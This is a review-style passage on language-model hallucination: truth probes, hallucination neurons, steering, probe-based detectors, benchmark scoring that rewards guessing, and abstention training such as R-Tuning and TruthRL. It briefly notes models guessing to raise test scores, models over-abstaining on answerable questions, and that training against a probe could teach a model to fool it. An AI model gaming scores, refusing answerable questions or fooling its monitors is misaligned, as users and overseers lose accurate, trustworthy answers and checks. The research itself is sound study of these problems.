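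Poulis and colleagues showed that whether a probe generalizes to negated statements depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on the original statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

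Even in later layers, the probes worked best when the model only had to recall facts, and were less reliable when it had to count how many of five cities were in Germany or work out a sum with several steps. Telling the model to assess whether the statement was correct also changed the direction, and could make a probe work on more kinds of factual statements. The tests covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

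Researchers disagree about how general these failures are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, but it sets a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task usually fail on another, and that most pairs of probes point in near-orthogonal directions. However, it counts even directions only a little more than 60 degrees apart as near-orthogonal.

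*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on each. A general direction therefore seems to exist, but a probe trained on narrow data may not find it. Probes transferred much better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models, so post-training seems to separate how models represent the two. Developers who want a probe to detect sycophantic lies should include examples in its training data.

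### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six open models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output at the words that gave the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, using a penalty that reduced most of its weights to zero and left between one and 35 neurons in every 100,000.

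These few neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They usually also detected wrong answers to biomedical questions and to questions about things that do not exist. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43%, which is below chance.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers under pressure and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result. The classifiers also worked on the base models, which suggests that the neurons acquire this role in pretraining. Gao and colleagues found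 that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons was not enough to fix the problem, since a model must also remain helpful.

A later replication supports using these neurons for detection more than for repair. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested two models with four billion parameters. Using at most nine of 348,160 neurons, they detected wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.61–0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

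The particular neurons mattered less than the original result suggested. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 of them in one model and found that 19 closely matched the activity of other neurons the classifier had left out. Resampling the training data changed which neurons the classifier picked, and changing the penalty on its weights made it pick mostly different ones. The signal appears to be spread over many similar neurons, any of which could serve as a detector.

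Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect was statistically significant, but a remedy would have raised accuracy. There are two reasons for caution. The automatic judge counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may come from additional refusals. Cavus and colleagues also kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on those whose activity predicted hallucination.

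### Inference-time intervention

If a model's activations contain a direction for truth, a developer could push them along it while the model writes. Li and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called inference-time intervention, which leaves the model's training unchanged:

1. Feed the model questions with true and false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
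2. Train a probe on each head and keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones. Measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along θ.
4. Each time the model generates a token, add α × σ × θ to the output of each chosen head.

The developer chooses the strength α. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 for LLaMA-7B. The method takes almost no extra computation because the added vectors are constant, and it needs only a few hundred labeled examples.

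The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model and method | Truthful × informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-7B with intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-7B with worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B with both | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Alpaca with intervention | 65.1% | 66.6% |
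| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna with intervention | 74.0% | 88.6% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The intervention doubled Alpaca's score, a large gain for a method that needs so few resources. It raised Alpaca's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. On LLaMA-7B itself, putting worked examples in the prompt did better than the intervention, and combining the two added only about two points.

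The intervention also had side effects. Judging from the scores, the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. Its cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell by about half. When the intervention was stronger, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often.

Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA, unadjusted, to other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU. In the first two tests, the model only had to rank the true answer above a plausible false one, so these results do not show that it would write more true answers.

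### What later tests of steering found

These scores are out of date because the models are from 2023 and TruthfulQA no longer separates the best models. Researchers also cannot reproduce them exactly. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) reports different scores, which it attributes to OpenAI having withdrawn the GPT-3 models that graded the original answers.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment with 16 of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads and added a comparison with randomly chosen heads. With the original method, intervening on the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than intervening on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch replaced the simple direction from false to true with an edit optimized to favor truthful answers, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They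 also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where an optimized edit was as effective as fine-tuning the model, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

Steering can therefore make a model more truthful without showing where, or whether, the model represents truth. In the experiment, fine-tuning the model on the same kind of data also gave a far better balance of truthful and informative answers than the original intervention.

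Later methods try to limit the damage. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering every answer equally strongly can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Its method intervenes only when a probe detects a problem, and scores much higher than the original model on TruthfulQA. *Steer2Edit* (2026) instead edits selected parts of the model, and keeps more of its ability in mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning at a given level of truthfulness. *LinEAS* (2025) reports modest gains of up to almost 5 and 7 percentage points on two multiple-choice scores from TruthfulQA.

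Steering is also unreliable beyond this test. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that the effects of steering vary with the wording of the prompt, the model and the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found small average effects on several datasets.

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have reported using steering to make a deployed model more truthful. One reason may be that a developer who can change a model's activations can usually fine-tune the model too, and fine-tuning worked better than steering on the questions Wang and Veitch used.

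### Probes as detectors

Reading activations without changing them avoids the side effects of steering. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by checking each item with a web search, and its labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases.

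On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe for invented items had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the adjusted probe caught 72% of invented ones. In an answer with 90 genuine items and ten invented ones, it would flag about nine genuine items and seven invented ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

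A probe trained on one model also worked on text from another, usually with a loss of only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC. Much of the signal must therefore come from the text itself, not from information available only to the model that wrote it. This lets developers reuse the expensive labels, but it weakens the idea that the probe reveals what the writing model "knows".

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make a model abstain. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it whenever the probe's score was high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They judged this too unreliable for production.

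Probes can also guide training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to reward a model for retracting or correcting claims that another probe has flagged. Training a model to satisfy a probe could teach it to fool the probe. The method makes this harder by computing the reward from the activations of the original model, which does not change during training.

Google already uses probes in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could detect these requests as well as a separate language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and determined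 attackers could still get around them. Detecting falsehoods is harder in one respect, because an invented birthday looks like any other date, whereas a request for help with an attack is visible in the prompt.

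## Tests that reward guessing

Stated confidence and internal probes can identify many doubtful answers, and a model could say "I don't know" instead of giving them, but that would lower its score on most tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after post-training. Many techniques reduce the errors left by pretraining, but developers choose between these techniques largely by test scores, and models that guess score higher on the usual tests.

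### Why any guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI points out that under this scoring, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove this generally. If a question has n plausible answers and at least one must earn the point, then whatever the model believes about the question, the most likely answer has at least a 1/n chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best reply. The proof doesn't cover questions to which "unknown" is the correct answer, which a few tests include on purpose.

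SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, shows the effect in practice. One question is about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on the set, once with each question alone and once with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

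| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy before had come more from declining to answer than from lacking the answers. Declining was also justified, since only about 9% of the answers it added by guessing were right. Those answers covered about 62% of the questions and raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points.

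OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy score, so a lower score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a model. The company also acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues claim that accuracy scores influence many small decisions in the same direction. This is plausible, but they do not measure how large the influence is.

### Making wrong answers cost something

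Some exams for people discourage blind guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it.

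| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores higher on average by abstaining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores from the version with penalties, so both versions rank models identically.

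The penalty L is hard to choose because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. If the tester keeps the penalty secret, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a sensible model may score lower than one whose caution happens to match the tester's choice.

One proposal, called an open rubric, is to write the scoring rule into the question itself. The question might end with a note that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A tester can then repeat the question with a higher penalty and see whether the model becomes more cautious. When the penalty is zero, the tester uses the note to ask for a best guess, so a model that usually abstains when unsure knows to answer and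 doesn't lose points for its caution.

### Ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten widely used tests give credit for expressing uncertainty. Eight came from the 2025 versions of two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models try to fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

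Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty fix or says it couldn't find one. Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but its main score counts only correct answers.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that admits to not knowing may score lower than one with errors, because the instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations.

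Kalai and colleagues examined only ten tests, which they chose for their influence. HELM's full collection contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct choice. But developers cite the prominent tests when they announce models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, included results from GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Guessing is also less harmful in some of these tests than in others. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, argues in its announcement *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. By that reasoning, tests of factual knowledge such as GPQA need a penalty more urgently than SWE-bench does.

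### An experiment with open rubrics

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a developer more willing to adopt a remedy for hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. The remedy was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
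3. If they are, the software returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

They began with bare questions. The published results include the share of right answers and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model, bare questions | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
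| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about 33% of the questions. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced right answers by 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 19. It would therefore have raised that model's score under any penalty above roughly half a point per wrong answer, and the other models' scores under even smaller penalties.

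Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question and repeated the test.

| Model, open rubric | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0 with check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When the question included the rule, the check raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. But the small gains at a penalty of zero come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining when they disagreed. Those gains show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence that abstaining has stopped lowering accuracy.

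The check also helped when the models were not told about the penalty. With a hidden penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty in the question changed how the models themselves answered. This alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, which left less for the check to fix and reduced the check's benefit for Grok 4 from 0.19 to 0.04.

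The models still responded far too weakly to the stated penalty. They abstained more as it rose, with one exception, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have done.

The experiment used default settings and one deliberately simple remedy, a check that needs at least twice as much computation as answering once. It shows which scores would reward a developer for adopting the check, but no test of finished models can determine whether developers would respond to those scores.

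### Limits of open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests resemble real use more closely than tests that state their penalties in one respect, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. This is a serious limitation of stating penalties, since a developer could train a model to be careful whenever a prompt mentions one, and the model might still guess in ordinary conversations. Tests with hidden but sensible penalties could measure whether a model can work out the stakes for itself, which open rubrics don't. But someone would have to decide how bad each error is, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to be difficult.

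Grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I'd guess 1837, but I'm not sure". Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its confidence, so they would count this reply as a success if the model really is unsure. Kalai and colleagues would like to extend their scoring to hedged replies but have not done so.

Another possible objection is that the problem will fade as models learn more facts and look up the rest. OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. That is true, but it doesn't show how often users ask such questions, and a model that knows more does make fewer errors even if it guesses just as freely.

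### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalizes guessing is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each remaining question has one short, exact answer. All are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

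In AA-Omniscience, models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty for a wrong answer is, so the test is only partly an open rubric.

A language model then sorts the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. The instructions also count a reply as no attempt if it offers some possibilities after "I don't know," so a clearly labeled guess neither gains nor loses points.

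If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold too rigid to suit every situation, though arguably better than the usual threshold of zero.

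Of the first 36 models, only three had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a net score of roughly −10.

These results also showed a weakness in the net score. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and finished fourth, although every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, and answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three, rather than one in two.

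Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

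### Results in late 2026

The published figures do not include the share of all questions a model gets wrong, but readers can calculate it from the accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high reasoning effort, an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. The model therefore failed to get 42% of questions right, and it gave a wrong answer to 11% of those, or about 5% of all questions.

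As of early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, which is about 12%. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right. Fable 5.2 knows much more than Carbon, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

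The better model depends on the penalty for an error. The net score sets that penalty at 1, but readers can rescore the same figures with other penalties. The table's accuracy figure for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its published net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50%.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
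| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. At a penalty of 3, it is level with Carbon and Argon, within the rounding of the published figures. At a penalty of 9, Argon comes first, although it has the lowest accuracy of the four. The calculation assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A model told that a wrong answer loses nine points should abstain more, and testing with an open rubric, which states the penalty, would show whether it does.

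A hallucination rate can also mislead if it is quoted without the model's effort setting. Google's Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% when it reasons for longer. It evidently attempts more doubtful questions with longer reasoning, though the rate alone doesn't measure how many more it gets right. Effort makes less difference for Fable 5.2. Its net score falls from 67 at maximum effort to 64 at high effort, and its accuracy falls from 79% to 77%.

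The results for Fable 5.2 also include some answers from another model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its service can pass that request to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of all tasks, mostly on scientific questions.

### What each measure hides

Accuracy scores treat a wrong answer and an abstention the same, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe. The hallucination rate, on the other hand, doesn't show how many questions a model can answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort. This needn't be surprising because, as OpenAI explains, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

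The term "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. Fable 5.2 has a rate of 57%, but about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, leaving aside partially correct replies. The comparable figures are 7% for Carbon and 21% for Opus 5.5.

A model can even have a higher hallucination rate than another model while making fewer errors. On the original questions, Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64% in November 2025, so it answered 39% of all questions wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which means it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 made fewer errors because it knew many more of the answers, even though it was more likely to guess when it didn't know.

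The net score combines knowledge and caution, so a reader can't tell from it which has changed. Fable 5.1 had the same net score as Fable 5, although its accuracy was 1.8 points higher, because it also gave wrong answers to about 1.8% more of the questions. Users might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can check answers easily, and Fable 5 if they can't.

Reporting all three measures avoids most of these problems, but leaderboards usually rank models by a single number. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues found gave no credit for uncertainty. The change is close to what they recommended, because the penalty for guessing now affects a prominent ranking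 instead of a separate test that developers can ignore.

The effect on the ranking is small, however. In the current index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that still counts only right answers.

The weights also mean that a model can lose points by correctly answering questions it used to decline. Its hallucination rate goes up because the same number of errors is divided by a smaller number of questions it did not get right. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered an extra 1% of all questions, each of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14. The model would lose 0.04 points overall despite making no new errors. Replacing the hallucination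 rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly would remove this flaw.

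## Training models to admit what they do not know

Tests that penalize wrong answers give developers a reason to train models to abstain, but ordinary post-training can teach models to guess. The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't know which facts the model learned in pretraining. If an example gives a birthday the model never saw, training on it may teach the model to state a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

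### What fine-tuning on unknown facts does

Zorik Gekhman and others tested the effect of such examples in 2024. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on other models. To find out what each model knew, the researchers asked it questions about facts from Wikipedia, repeating each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on known facts left out of the training data.

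Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, learned the question-and-answer format in the first pass or two over the data and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Its accuracy fell to 78% as it went on to learn the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained it on known facts alone, it finished at 96%. Models in the 2024 experiment had likewise learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them.

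Teaching a model new facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knew, and the loss seems to depend on how much the new names resemble familiar ones. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and trained a model on which real country each belonged to. Some had city-like names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million facts about places with city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while facts about coded places never lowered it by more than four. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the model's internal representations of the new names became more similar to those of real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for the most city-like names. If the cause were a habit of answering regardless of what the model knows, both kinds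 of names should have done similar damage.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple picture of memory. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by an amount proportional to

k(Bergadena) · k(Milan),

where k is the list of numbers that represents a name inside the model, and the dot stands for the sum of the products. The more alike the two names are to the model, the larger this side effect. After enough updates, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

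The experiment is good evidence that interference, more than a habit of guessing, causes models to lose facts they once had. It does not show whether fine-tuning also teaches guessing, because every held-out question was about a fact the model knew. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on four sets of factual questions. The model declined to answer about 15% of them before ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and none afterward, while its share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 75%. Its accuracy also fell, from 32% to 25%, so this model may have both lost knowledge and learned to guess.

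Developers can reduce interference fairly easily. In self-distillation, the developer trains the model briefly on known facts, saves a copy, and then continues training with a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, the developer can update only its attention layers, which kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93%.

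Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting when models were trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where the facts are incidental. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation didn't make the replies less helpful. However, preserving known facts doesn't teach a model to decline questions about facts it never learned.

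### Replacing answers with "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach abstention is to change the answers in the training data. Wei and colleagues used a version of a method called R-Tuning:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with random sampling.
2. If none of the 256 answers is right, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting mixture.

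The cutoff in the second step can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and guesses dates uniformly at random. The chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right is 1 − (364/365)²⁵⁶, or about 50%. About half of such birthdays would therefore be counted as known, and fine-tuning would still teach the model to state them.

The labels also go out of date, because they are fixed in the training data while what the model knows keeps changing during training. Yona and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox. A wrong label teaches the model either to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows or to answer confidently about one it doesn't.

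Researchers typically score these methods by dividing the test questions into those the original model got right and those it got wrong, as *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes. The trained model should keep answering the first group and decline the second. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained to abstain can decline too many questions or continue to hallucinate.

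In Wei and colleagues' tests, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained too often on some questions and too rarely on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, it declined 91.3% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. But on questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", it declined only 5.8% and got 43.7% wrong, slightly more than the model without R-Tuning. It had evidently learned to abstain based on a question's form, which is a poor guide to whether it can answer the question.

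### Separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the answers the model gives at each stage of training. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and in ten attempts the model is right twice, wrong five times and abstains three times. The average reward is (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves 1.3 for a right answer, 0.3 for an abstention and −0.7 for a wrong answer. (The algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs.) Training therefore makes both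 right answers and abstentions more likely. If the model later gets the question right six times, wrong twice and abstains twice, the average is 0.4. Subtracting it leaves −0.4 for an abstention, so training makes abstentions less likely.

Now suppose that every response except a right answer earns −1. The average in the first group is then −0.6, and wrong answers and abstentions both fall 0.4 below it. Training discourages both equally, so it does not favor admitting ignorance over guessing.

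The table shows average results on the four sets of questions when no documents were available to consult. The abstention column and the last column are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
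| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward for right answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

TruthRL removed more than half of Llama's wrong answers and lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. This slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the same amount of training could have made the model more accurate. TruthRL was 5.7 percentage points less accurate with Llama, and 10 points less accurate with Qwen, than the version that rewarded only right answers. Even so, it avoided seven wrong answers for every right answer it lost with Llama, and nearly six with Qwen.

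R-Tuning made Llama abstain about as often as TruthRL did, but the answers Llama gave were no more reliable than before. Either it declined too many questions it could have answered correctly, or the fine-tuning made its remaining answers worse. TruthRL also generalized better to the mathematics problems, where the model declined 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than it did without TruthRL training.

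A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the probability of being correct. With a reward of a for abstaining, answering scores higher on average only if p is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG, their training question set, this time with documents supplied.

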